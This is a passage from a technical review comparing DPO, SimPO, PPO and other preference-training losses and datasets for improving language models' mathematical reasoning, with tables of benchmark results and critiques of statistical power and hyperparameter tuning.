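To save memory, Li trained the 7B models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, but trained every parameter of the smaller models. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li tested three methods at 3B with and without it and found almost no difference, so Li attributes the reversal to model size.

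That check is limited because it doesn't include full training of a 7B model, which Li's hardware could not handle. The agreement at 3B is also suspiciously exact. SimPO scored 6.90% with both full training and LoRA, and SFT scored 18.04% with both in the original runs. SFT and DPO also tied at 33.97% at 0.5B. These ties could be coincidences, but having several in one study is a reason to repeat the comparison before relying on it.

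### Did 19 alternatives fail to beat DPO?

In the second experiment, Li trained the 1.5B model five times with each of 20 losses. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. ORPO scored highest at 53.9% and SimPO lowest at 38.2%. Only SimPO's difference from DPO was statistically significant. Li concludes that changing the loss brings a negligible gain of about one point, and that practitioners can safely keep the original DPO loss.

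With 19 comparisons, a few will look impressive by luck. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 19 and accepts only p-values below 0.0026. This is a sound precaution, but with five runs per method it leaves a test that can miss large effects. If two methods each vary by 2.3 points from run to run, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

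√(2.3²/5 + 2.3²/5) ≈ 1.45 points

With so few runs, a t-test needs a difference of about 4.3 standard errors, or roughly 6 points, to reach that threshold. A method would need a true lead of nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing. Li's claim that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference is far from correct.

ORPO's 4.1-point lead did not pass the significance test. Neither did the 8.1-point deficit of AlphaPO, another reference-free loss, whose runs varied by 5.1 points. ORPO's lead may well be luck. Even with no real differences, 19 independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value as low as ORPO's 0.013 a little under a quarter of the time. But a four-point lead on GSM8K would matter to a developer, and the experiment could not have confirmed one.

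The top of the ranking may not be random. The second-placed loss, at 53.6%, is listed as DPOP, which is probably DPO-Positive. Both DPOP and ORPO also push up the chosen answer's own probability. SFT, which does only that, scored 54.4% in the main comparison, more than any of the 20 preference losses.

Li reports that 12 of the 20 loss functions ended with identical loss values for all five seeds, apparently because of the same fault. Yet the table gives every method a spread in accuracy, even though the models always chose the most likely token at test time. These results are hard to reconcile, so the standard deviations may not measure variation between runs.

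Li concludes that model size matters most (about 50 points), followed by the type of training (10), online versus offline learning (9), and the loss function (1). The online learning figure comes from SGRPO, a form of reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which scored 58.0% at 1.5B and needed about 12 times the processor time of SFT. The model size figure partly reflects formatting. With LoRA, DPO's strict score was about 68 points higher at 7B than at 3B, but the untrained models' scores already differed by 65.

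The study never varied the preference pairs, so its ranking does not include data. Its experiments therefore do not test Li's advice that the field should put its effort into better data rather than new losses, though that advice may be good. They do support the narrower point that a loss with unsuitable settings can lower scores by ten points.

### A comparison with tuned settings

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and SimPO with six other losses, tuning each method separately and always starting from an SFT model. For mathematics, they trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 52,864 pairs of worked solutions from UltraInteract, the dataset Yuan and colleagues built for Eurus. They tried six values of β for DPO, from 0.001 to 0.2, and eleven for SimPO, from 0.1 to 20.

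They conclude that, after tuning, every other method does about as well as DPO or worse. On the mathematics tests, they found no consistent difference between methods that score responses with a reference model and methods that score them without one. They tried more β values for SimPO than for DPO, so insufficient tuning is unlikely to explain why SimPO did not outperform DPO.

They did find a difference between *pairwise* and *pointwise* losses. DPO, SimPO, IPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Four others, including NCA, are pointwise, meaning they raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately. On mathematics, the pairwise losses matched or beat the pointwise ones at both model sizes, and their advantage was clearer on chat tests with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

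A pairwise loss does not change if the scores of both answers to a prompt rise or fall by the same amount, but a pointwise loss does. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to move scores up or down when it could be learning to rank difficult pairs. They expect this to matter for moderately difficult tasks, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and both kinds of loss fail on very hard ones.

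This result fits poorly with the work on displacement, which attributes the problem to the loss not penalizing a fall in both scores. It also conflicts with the Eurus results, where NCA helped and DPO hurt on pairs from the same collection, although the Eurus models were different and also trained on chat pairs. Since a careful search over β removes the disadvantage of pairwise losses, some of DPO's poor results with Eurus may have come from its settings.

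Judging by the same search, Li's β of 0.1 was probably not ideal for either method. On the chat and summarisation tasks, the best β for SimPO was between 0.5 and 2, although the team also tried 0.05 and 0.1. For DPO, it was between 0.003 and 0.05. The best values for mathematics could be different, because the answers are different.

Their summary slightly overstates DPO's performance on chat. SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score of all eight methods with Mistral 7B, and the two scored about the same on the summarisation task, with 91.6% for SimPO and 91.2% for DPO. The reference model did seem to help in one case, when the team cut the SFT data to 1–5% of the full set. DPO and IPO then did better on chat than the other methods. A developer whose SFT model is weak may therefore have more reason to keep the reference model.

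### Fast and slow answers

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) also trained models with DPO and SimPO on identical pairs, but the pairs contain no mathematics. Their dataset has 2,000 questions that invite a common bias, such as overconfidence. Each question has one answer that reflects fast, intuitive thinking (psychologists' System 1) and one that reflects slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). When the question is whether someone will ace an interview, the fast answer is a confident yes, and the slow answer recommends preparing. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers from an expert's examples, and the expert revised about a fifth of them.

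They trained each model twice, once with the slow answer as the chosen one and once with the labels reversed. The starting models were Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. The settings followed the SimPO paper's advice, with a β of 2.5 for SimPO and of 0.01 or 0.001 for DPO. The averages over their six arithmetic tests, which include GSM8K, come out as follows:

| Model | Before | DPO, slow chosen | SimPO, slow chosen | DPO, fast chosen | SimPO, fast chosen |
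|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.8% | 82.8% | 83.0% | 76.3% | 78.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.7% | 67.2% | 67.6% | 64.7% | 65.2% |

When the slow answers are the chosen ones, DPO and SimPO differ by less than half a point. Reversing the labels changes the average by 6.5 points for DPO and 4.6 for SimPO with Llama, and by about 2.4 points for either method with Mistral. In this experiment, the preferred style of answer mattered much more than the algorithm.

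Individual tests show larger gaps. Llama scored 54.7% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, after SimPO and 49.2% after DPO. But AQuA has only 254 questions, so the gap is 14 answers. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, DPO led by 3.7 points. On GSM8K, Llama scored 79.4% with both methods, and Mistral scored one point higher with DPO.

DPO had larger side effects than SimPO. Training Llama to prefer slow answers lowered its score on StrategyQA, a test of common-sense reasoning, by 6.7 points with DPO and 0.2 with SimPO. Mistral's score fell by 8.6 points with DPO and 1.7 with SimPO. When Llama was trained to prefer fast answers, DPO lowered its score on one of the arithmetic tests by 13.5 points, four times as much as SimPO did. DPO's very small β may be responsible, because it only weakly restrains the policy.

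This near-tie is limited evidence for developers of reasoning models, for two reasons. First, Ziabari and colleagues adjusted the answers to nearly equal length, at 82 and 84 tokens on average. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removes most of the effect of length normalisation, which accounted for most of SimPO's lead on chat. In practice, one solution to a problem can be several times as long as another. Second, the pairs train the model to answer in a particular manner, not to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

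### Mathematics pairs without SimPO

Two further studies compare DPO with its other rivals. Neither includes SimPO, but both show how far a ranking can depend on the set-up.

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) built preference pairs from single steps of GSM8K solutions. The chosen answer is the correct next step, and the rejected answer is the same step with random digits, so "48/2 = 24 clips" might become "32/4 = 19 clips". Falcon2-11B scored 55.4% on GSM8K after SFT. DPO raised that to 58.9%, compared with 56.4% for IPO, 55.4% for ORPO and 54.6% for KTO.

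DPO's gain is surprising because near-identical pairs are supposed to be especially hard for it. One possible reason is that each answer is a single sentence, so there are few words after the corrupted digits for DPO to harm. When Lahlou and colleagues extended the pairs to the end of the solution, DPO's score fell by 1.3 points.

The ranking is less trustworthy. The team chose settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test problems, which favors methods whose settings were searched more widely, and DPO's search was the widest. They tuned DPO's learning rate, number of passes and β, then reused that learning rate and number of passes for IPO and KTO and varied only β. ORPO did best at a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, the lowest they tried and 800 times lower than DPO's. At that rate the model barely changes, and ORPO's score was within 0.01 points of the SFT model's. The team found no setting at which ORPO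 helped, which could be due to the method or to the search.

Changing the rejected answers had a larger effect than changing the loss. When a small Gemma model wrote the wrong steps and random digits were added, DPO scored 53.7%, lower than the model scored before any training. With wrong steps from Llama 7B, DPO scored 56.1%. The best and worst of the three sources of wrong steps differed by 5.2 points, compared with 4.3 points for the best and worst algorithms.

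Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on Mistral 7B. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, so this is chat data again, and they used β = 0.1 throughout. They started from three versions of the model and got these GSM8K scores:

| Starting model | SFT only | DPO | IPO | CPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT version | 26.8% | 30.6% | 31.3% | 27.9% | 34.7% |
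| Base model, no SFT | – | 36.0% | 19.9% | 34.2% | 42.2% |
| Instruct version | 37.7% | 33.6% | 38.1% | 38.5% | 38.3% |

KTO came first in two rows and a close second in the third. IPO dropped from second place to last when the team skipped SFT. On GSM8K, DPO scored lower than KTO from every starting point, although Lahlou and colleagues cite this study as confirmation that DPO outperforms its variants.

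The first row also conflicts with the SimPO paper, in which DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the score of an SFT version of Mistral 7B from 28.1% to 21.8%. Saeidi and colleagues used the same dataset, and DPO raised the score of a very similar model from 26.8% to 30.6%. One difference is that they used batches of only eight pairs, which means many more updates. Whatever the cause, the effect of DPO differed by ten points between the two laboratories, about as much as DPO and SimPO differed in Li's 1.5B models.

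### The results side by side

Among these studies, only Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both DPO and SimPO on pairs of mathematics solutions, so their finding of no advantage for SimPO deserves the most weight. Li tested the widest range of model sizes, but used settings that suit DPO better. In the last column, a plus sign means SimPO scored higher than DPO.

| Study | Training pairs | Model size | Was each method tuned? | Difference on reasoning tests |
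|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Mathematics solutions | 7B, 14B | Yes | SimPO no better than DPO |
| Li | The models' own GSM8K attempts | 0.5B to 7B | No | GSM8K: −7.9 (0.5B), −10.4 (1.5B), −7.5 (3B), +2.0 (7B); MATH: +0.2 (1.5B) |
| Ziabari and colleagues | Fast and slow answers, slow chosen | 7B, 8B | No, settings based on the SimPO paper | Average of six arithmetic tests: +0.4 (7B), +0.2 (8B) |
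| Meng and colleagues | Chat | 7B, 8B | Yes, for chat | GSM8K: −7.2 to +0.9 |
| Lahlou and colleagues | GSM8K steps with random digits | 11B | Yes, on the test problems, DPO most | No SimPO; DPO 2.5 to 4.3 points ahead of IPO, ORPO and KTO |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Chat | 7B | No | No SimPO; KTO 4.1 to 6.1 points ahead of DPO |

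## Do the data change reasoning results more than the algorithm does?

With suitable settings, swapping DPO for SimPO usually changes mathematics scores by only a point or two. Several experiments that kept DPO but changed the preference pairs changed scores by five points or more. By this comparison, the data matter more, but the answer depends on the range of data and algorithms compared. Replacing chat pairs with mathematics pairs is a much bigger change than correcting some labels, and replacing DPO with reinforcement learning is a much bigger change than replacing it with SimPO. The fairest evidence comes from studies that vary both the data and the algorithm from the same starting model.

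### Relabelling the SimPO paper's pairs

Meng and colleagues ran one such experiment, although they did not present it that way. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with nine methods on pairs of its own answers ranked by PairRM. Later they ranked the answers again with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, and repeated the training. The table gives the GSM8K scores, with the changes calculated before rounding:

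| Method | PairRM labels | ArmoRM labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.8% | 54.5% | +4.7 |
| SimPO | 50.7% | 55.7% | +4.9 |
| R-DPO | 43.9% | 53.0% | +9.1 |
| IPO | 58.2% | 56.3% | −1.9 |
| KTO | 57.0% | 66.4% | +9.4 |
| CPO | 67.4% | 67.8% | +0.4 |
| ORPO | 64.6% | 66.7% | +2.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 66.6% | 68.2% | +1.7 |
| RRHF | 66.1% | 58.7% | −7.4 |

Relabelling the data changed reasoning scores about five times as much as switching between DPO and SimPO did. The new labels added nearly five points under either method, while the two methods differed by 0.9 points with the old labels and 1.1 with the new ones. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gap between the methods could easily be due to chance, but the effect of the labels probably isn't. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, relabelling raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points for DPO and 9.0 for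 SimPO, which is also more than SimPO's lead over DPO with either set of labels.

Meng and colleagues also changed SimPO's settings when they changed the labels, so the labels may not account for all of SimPO's gain. DPO's gain was very similar, however, which suggests that the labels account for most of it. Even with the better labels, preference training left the model below the 68.7% it had scored before.

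Across all nine methods, however, the new labels raised the score by an average of only 2.6 points, and they lowered it for IPO and RRHF. The best and worst methods differed by 23.5 points with the old labels and 15.2 with the new ones. R-DPO, which is DPO with an added correction for length, came last both times. In this experiment, the labels mattered more than the algorithm if the choice is only between DPO and SimPO, but the algorithm mattered more if the options include CPO or SLiC-HF (an older ranking loss with an SFT term).

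### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

Geng and colleagues varied the data much more widely. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from pairs whose chosen answers are no better than its own, and that training on such pairs can take it beyond the level of the chosen answers, even when SFT on those answers would not help or would hurt.

The first test used something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training.

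| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT reduced the number of headings in the model's answers towards three, while DPO raised it far above three. The model learned from the DPO pairs to use more headings, even though every answer in them had fewer than its own. Training on such pairs also carries a risk, because they show that more headings are better but not how many are enough. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading.

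For their main experiment, they started from the SFT version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. They kept the original prompts but replaced the GPT-4o-rated answers, which came mostly from much larger models, with answers from two small models of neighbouring sizes. This gave them about 265,000 pairs per dataset, on which they trained with DPO. The columns headed "chosen model" show how well the model that wrote the chosen answers does on each test by itself:

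| Pairs | GSM8K, chosen model | GSM8K after DPO | MATH, chosen model | MATH after DPO | Average of 11 tests after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 76.0% | – | 31.2% | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2% | 79.8% | 41.6% | 39.9% | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7% | 81.5% | 39.6% | 40.9% | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7% | 83.4% | 63.1% | 42.6% | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 84.2% | – | 42.6% | 63.0 |

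The best of the cheap datasets matched the original one. The clearest support for the hypothesis comes from GSM8K, where the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scores ten points lower than the Tülu model, yet pairs built from the Qwen model's answers raised the Tülu model's score by nearly four points.

MATH is a weaker test of the idea because all three small models were already better at it than the Tülu model, with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scoring twice as high. The pairs are "weak" only on average over the 11 tests. The 11.4-point gain on MATH could therefore come from imitating a better teacher as well as from the contrast between the answers.

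Geng and colleagues looked through the pairs to see how the answers differed. In some mathematics and coding pairs, the larger model was right and the smaller one wrong. In others, the prompt allowed a short reply, and the larger model wrote out its reasoning while the smaller one gave only the answer. The second kind could raise mathematics scores by making the trained model more likely to work through the steps, without teaching it any new mathematics.

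### How large must the gap be?

To find out how much the gap matters, they built preference pairs from all 21 two-model combinations of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, always preferring the larger model's answer. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the difference between two models' average ratings was their quality delta. The average score over the 11 tests rose with the delta up to a delta of about 0.55, then levelled off.

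Two datasets made the model worse than it was before training. Both paired chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. Training on these pairs caused likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that it does more harm here because even the rejected answers were much better than the model's own, so training pushed the model away from good behaviour.

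With DPO held fixed, changing the data could move the average from below 57.2 to above 63. But most datasets gave similar results once the delta was large enough, and improving the chosen answers beyond about the quality of the model's own made little difference. A developer whose pairs already have a large enough delta may gain little from increasing it.

The team also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates points in a space of d dimensions with a flat boundary. A *student* classifier learns to prefer the labels of one *teacher* to those of a worse one. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's parameters and the ideal ones, so that a perfect classifier has α = 1. Training improves the student if

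(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α_s²) − α_s · e > 0

where c, r and s stand for the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student, and e measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the direction of the student's existing errors. The first part is the useful signal. It depends on the gap between the teachers, whatever their absolute quality, and it shrinks as the student approaches perfection. In a space with many dimensions, errors from unrelated sources are nearly perpendicular, so e is usually small. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of such teacher pairs to help.

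The proof uses a loss with no reference model, which Geng and colleagues describe as SimPO without its normalisation, so the argument does not depend on anything specific to DPO. The proof also requires training to stop in time, because the student eventually begins to copy the teachers' errors. Language models are far more complicated than the setting of the proof, and the theorem does not account for the levelling-off at a delta of 0.55.

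### The same pairs with SimPO

Geng and colleagues then trained the Tülu model with SimPO on their best cheap dataset, the one from the 3- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models:

| Test | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.2% | 42.6% | 40.6% |
| GSM8K | 76.0% | 83.4% | 81.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 69.2% | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2% | 84.4% | 86.0% |
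| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2% | 36.1% | 28.4% |
| Average of 11 tests | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.4 |

DPO's average lead of one point across the 11 tests comes mostly from chat. Its 7.7-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 contributes 0.7 points to that average, and it leads by an average of only 0.3 points on the other ten tests. SimPO's loss on AlpacaEval 2 is surprising because the paper that introduced SimPO reported its steadiest lead on the length-controlled version of that test.

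DPO scores 2.0 points higher than SimPO on MATH and 1.6 points higher on GSM8K. The MATH gap is about twice the standard error of a difference between two scores, and the GSM8K gap is closer to one standard error. With only one run of each method, DPO may have a small real advantage or none. Poor tuning is not an obvious explanation for SimPO's lower scores, because the team tried four learning rates, four combinations of β and γ, and two dataset sizes. SimPO still delivered more than four-fifths of DPO's gain on MATH, so most of the improvement came from training on these pairs rather than from the choice of algorithm.

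When GPT-4o labelled the same pairs of answers, it agreed with the rule "prefer the larger model" 80.5% of the time. Training with DPO on GPT-4o's labels gave 40.6% on MATH, the same as SimPO's score, and an average of 62.9. In this setting, replacing either the algorithm or the labeller lowered the MATH score by two points, while choosing different answers turned an average gain of six points into a loss.

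### DPO against PPO

Replacing DPO with PPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, is a larger change of algorithm. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two on the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 and also trained it with DPO on 14 preference datasets. They concluded that data quality matters most and the algorithm second.

In the paper's abstract, good preference data improve results by up to 8%, and PPO beats DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics. Comparing these numbers can give the wrong impression of how much the data matter for reasoning, because they measure different skills against different baselines. The 8% is the gain over the SFT model in instruction following and truthfulness (8.6 and 12.7 points, respectively, in the detailed results), while the 2.5% is the gap between two methods of preference training.

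A fairer comparison uses the study's reasoning score, the average of GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. It was 47.8 before preference training. For five datasets, the team trained with both algorithms on the same labelled pairs:

| Pairs | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a question-and-answer site) | 47.8 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (votes by chatbot users) | 50.2 | 49.2 | −1.0 |
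| HH-RLHF (human labels) | 47.6 | 48.6 | +1.0 |
| Nectar (model-written answers) | 45.8 | 51.2 | +5.4 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4 ratings) | 50.9 | 52.0 | +1.1 |

Changing the preference pairs moves the score by up to 5.1 points under DPO and 4.2 under PPO, while switching from DPO to PPO raises it by 1.3 points on average. That supports the claim that data matter more, but Nectar is an exception. It was the worst of the five datasets for DPO and the second best for PPO, so switching algorithms there changed the score as much as switching datasets ever did. Without Nectar, PPO's average lead would be about 0.3 points.

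In the wider DPO comparison, mathematics data raised the reasoning score less than general chat data did. PRM800k, a set of mathematics solutions with human labels, raised it to 49.7, less than UltraFeedback's chat pairs did, though PRM800k supplied only about 7,000 pairs against UltraFeedback's 61,000. The scoring of answers also mattered. When Ivison and colleagues picked UltraFeedback's chosen answers by GPT-4's overall rating, the reasoning score was 48.8. When they averaged its ratings of separate qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, the score was 50.9. That change in labelling raised the score more than switching from DPO to PPO did on average.

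PPO trains on new answers from the model, so switching to PPO partly changes the data too. PPO also gives developers more ways to improve mathematics results, through its reward model and its prompts. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the GSM8K score from 53% to 58%. Using GSM8K's own training problems as prompts raised the best result to 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. But a PPO run on UltraFeedback took about three days on a large cluster, plus ten hours for the reward model, while a DPO run took nine hours.

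### What helps when the model already reasons?

Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 are general assistants. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the same question using Nemotron 8B, a model that already writes reasoning traces. They drew 16,500 problems from a public mathematics dataset and trained almost entirely with DPO, so their study varies the data but provides little evidence about the effect of the algorithm.

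They first compared pairs that took more resources to produce with pairs that took fewer. The first set contrasted correct and incorrect solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. The second set used solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, s1-7B, as the preferred answers and solutions from its 3-billion-parameter counterpart as the rejected ones, without checking either for correctness. Both sets improved Nemotron's mathematics by similar amounts. SFT on the s1-7B solutions made Nemotron worse at mathematics, which fits the delta learning hypothesis.

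Next they kept s1-3B as the source of rejected solutions and took chosen solutions from progressively stronger models, up to Nemotron 49B. A judge model rated each solution from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including step coherence, which is whether each step follows from the one before. As the source of chosen solutions improved, the average gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 to 2.08. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores on science and programming tests, which the training data did not cover, rose steadily. Lee and colleagues suggest that Nemotron was already so good at mathematics that the better pairs could improve it only a little.

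The most surprising result is that the correctness of the training solutions made little difference. Lee and colleagues sampled solutions to 3,500 problems from a smaller Nemotron model and tried all four pairings: correct preferred over incorrect (the usual choice), correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. The starting model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics, and the four trained versions scored between 71.9% (incorrect over incorrect) and 73.0% (correct over incorrect). On science tests, the four versions were within 0.7 points of each other.

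A choice that many developers treat as fundamental changed the result by 1.1 points, about as much as swapping DPO for SimPO often does. Lee and colleagues infer that the model learns mainly from the quality of the reasoning and less from the final answer. That is possible, but the experiment does not establish it. If the model gains even when training favours the wrong solution over the right one, the gain may come from something that all four datasets share, such as the problems or the smaller model's style. Chance may also explain part of such small differences. The result also conflicts with that of Geng and colleagues, who saw small losses on mathematics when they reversed the labels on pairs from a larger and a smaller Llama model.

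Selecting pairs by the size of the quality gap reduced the amount of data needed. Lee and colleagues paired chosen solutions from s1-32B with rejected ones from s1-3B, ranked the pairs by the judge's ratings, and kept those with the largest gaps. Training on the top 1,000 pairs raised scores on the harder mathematics tests by up to 2.3 points. With 5,000 pairs, scores were within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full set of 16,500. Step coherence was the most reliable basis for selection. However, the main results don't include a random set of 5,000 pairs as a control. If a random set had done equally well, that would show that this model needs fewer than 16,500 pairs, not that the selection worked.

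### Comparing public datasets

Developers often start from a dataset that others have published. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with DPO on five such datasets, using the same training settings throughout. The table gives GSM8K and MATH scores for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both after SFT on the Tülu 3 data. "ORPO mix" is the name of a dataset, which they also used with DPO.

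| Pairs | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 76.2% | 12.1% | 71.3% | 36.2% |
| Tülu 3 | 79.5% | 22.7% | 76.8% | 43.1% |
| ORPO mix | 82.0% | 20.4% | 77.3% | 41.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.5% | 18.8% | 74.9% | 39.2% |
| HelpSteer | 76.9% | 14.9% | 71.9% | 37.7% |
| Code pairs | 76.4% | 15.1% | 72.2% | 36.3% |
| UltraMix | 82.5% | 23.6% | 82.7% | 49.6% |

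Among the five published datasets, the best and worst differ by about 5.5 points on GSM8K and by 7 to 8 on MATH, for both models. These gaps are several times larger than the usual difference between DPO and SimPO. None of the five datasets lowered math scores. One of them was UltraFeedback, whose prompts sharply lowered Llama 3 Instruct's math scores when used for training in the SimPO paper. The same prompts can therefore raise or lower scores, depending on the starting model, the answers and the settings.

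The last row is the team's own mixture. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model label each prompt by topic, difficulty and quality, and used a reward model to score both answers. In four of the five datasets, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Their first mixture kept pairs that had good prompts and in which the reward model scored the chosen answer higher. Qwen did well with this mixture, but Llama scored lower on MATH than it had with the Tülu 3 pairs. They then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, followed by 3,000 pairs on general questions and reasoning. The finished dataset is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 one and gave all eight models their highest average scores. Qwen scored 6.4 points higher on MATH than with the Tülu 3 pairs, which is a large gain given that the team added no new answers to the existing data.

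These comparisons probably overstate the effect of data quality. The datasets differ greatly in size, so with the same settings the larger ones also give the model more updates. They also differ in subject. Mathematics makes up 29% of the ORPO mix and 17% of the Tülu 3 pairs, while about half of HelpSteer consists of requests for information. A dataset with more mathematics naturally teaches more of it. The best settings for one dataset may also be poor for another, as Mahadik and colleagues found, so a ranking at fixed settings partly reflects which dataset those settings suit.

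### Who should write the answers?

Evidence is mixed on whether preference pairs for mathematics should contain the model's own answers. Yan and colleagues found that a Baichuan2 model improved on both mathematics tests only when both solutions in each pair came from its own model family. But Geng and colleagues got large gains for a Llama-based model from pairs written entirely by Qwen models.

Geng and colleagues also tried making the model's own answers the chosen ones. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the rejected answers:

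| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 43.0% |
| SFT on the model's own answers | 82.9% | 42.2% |
| DPO, own answers preferred | 84.2% | 43.5% |
| DPO, smaller model's answers preferred | 83.4% | 42.3% |

The results fall in the order the hypothesis predicts, but each gain is half a point, well within sampling error, so they don't show that other models' answers are better. The Instruct model had already been trained extensively, whereas the Tülu model that gained so much had gone through only SFT and had more room to improve.

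Experiments with PPO give a cleaner test of a narrower question, how fresh the model's own answers need to be. Ivison and colleagues normally made one update per batch of new answers. When they generated eight times as many answers at once, and so trained partly on slightly outdated ones, a run took 12 hours instead of 60, and the average over all their tests fell from 61.7 to 61.1. That drop is small, but the average covers all skills, so the change for mathematics may be larger or smaller.

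The source of the answers could also affect DPO and SimPO differently. Suppose the model in training wrote the rejected answer and assigns it an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, while another model wrote the chosen answer, which averages −0.9 under the model in training. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO gives this pair an initial weight of σ(2.2) ≈ 0.90. If the model in training had written both answers and both averaged −0.3, the weight would be σ(1) ≈ 0.73. DPO starts at 0.5 in both cases. SimPO is therefore likely to react more strongly to unfamiliar chosen answers.

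The GSM8K scores in the SimPO paper show no consistent effect of the source of the training answers on the gap between SimPO and DPO. The Base models trained on other models' answers, and the Instruct models trained on their own. In each group, SimPO clearly trailed DPO with one model and nearly tied with it on the other. The groups differed in their starting models as well as their answers, and all the prompts came from a chat dataset, so the question remains open for mathematics.

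### When the settings matter more than the data

The largest effects on mathematics in these studies come from training runs that went wrong, not from better pairs or a better loss. Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO on the same pairs at three learning rates and tested it on GSM8K without worked examples. The starting model scored 78.5%. The trained model scored 77.9% at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, 77.0% at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 57.4% at 10⁻⁶. Doubling the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ lowered the score by almost 20 points, about four times the gain from the better reward model. The highest rate still gave the best chat results, so a developer who tuned only for chat would have picked it.

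SimPO trailed by ten points in Li's 1.5-billion-parameter models. That gap is also larger than the spread on GSM8K among the five public datasets, though it is probably due in large part to an unsuitable β.

Some models are much less sensitive to the algorithm and learning rate. Meng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with the same prompts and reward model, using answers generated by Gemma itself. It scored 87.4% on GSM8K before training, 88.5% after DPO, and between 87.4% and 88.3% after SimPO at three learning rates. Neither the algorithm nor the learning rate made a difference distinguishable from chance.

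Changing the data can hurt results just as badly. Ivison and colleagues repeated their best PPO recipe with Llama 3 8B and got a reasoning score of 60.8. When they added mathematics and coding prompts, which should have helped if anything, the score fell to 40.6. The same change had lowered the older 13-billion-parameter model's score by less than a point. They do not explain the drop, and a single run cannot show whether the prompts caused it or the training had become unstable.

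## Which method suits very long reasoning traces, and shortening them?

On reasoning data, DPO and SimPO differ most in how they treat length. DPO sums changes in log-probability over an answer's tokens, while SimPO averages the tokens' log-probabilities. A 10,000-token trace therefore changes how DPO behaves at a given β but does not change the scale of SimPO's loss. Researchers who want a model to reason more briefly often choose SimPO for this reason, but direct comparisons have given conflicting results on which method shortens traces more.

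### What 10,000 tokens do to each loss

Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in a 10,000-token trace by 0.001 nats, making each token about 0.1% more probable. DPO's log-ratio for the trace rises by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 nats, so at β = 0.1 the scaled margin rises by 1. SimPO's average log-probability rises by 0.001, so at β = 2 its score rises by 0.002. On a 100-token answer, the same per-token shift would raise DPO's scaled margin by 0.01 and SimPO's score by 0.002.

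This affects how soon each loss flattens. Take a pair of 10,000-token traces with equal average log-probabilities, and let training move every chosen token up and every rejected token down by the same amount:

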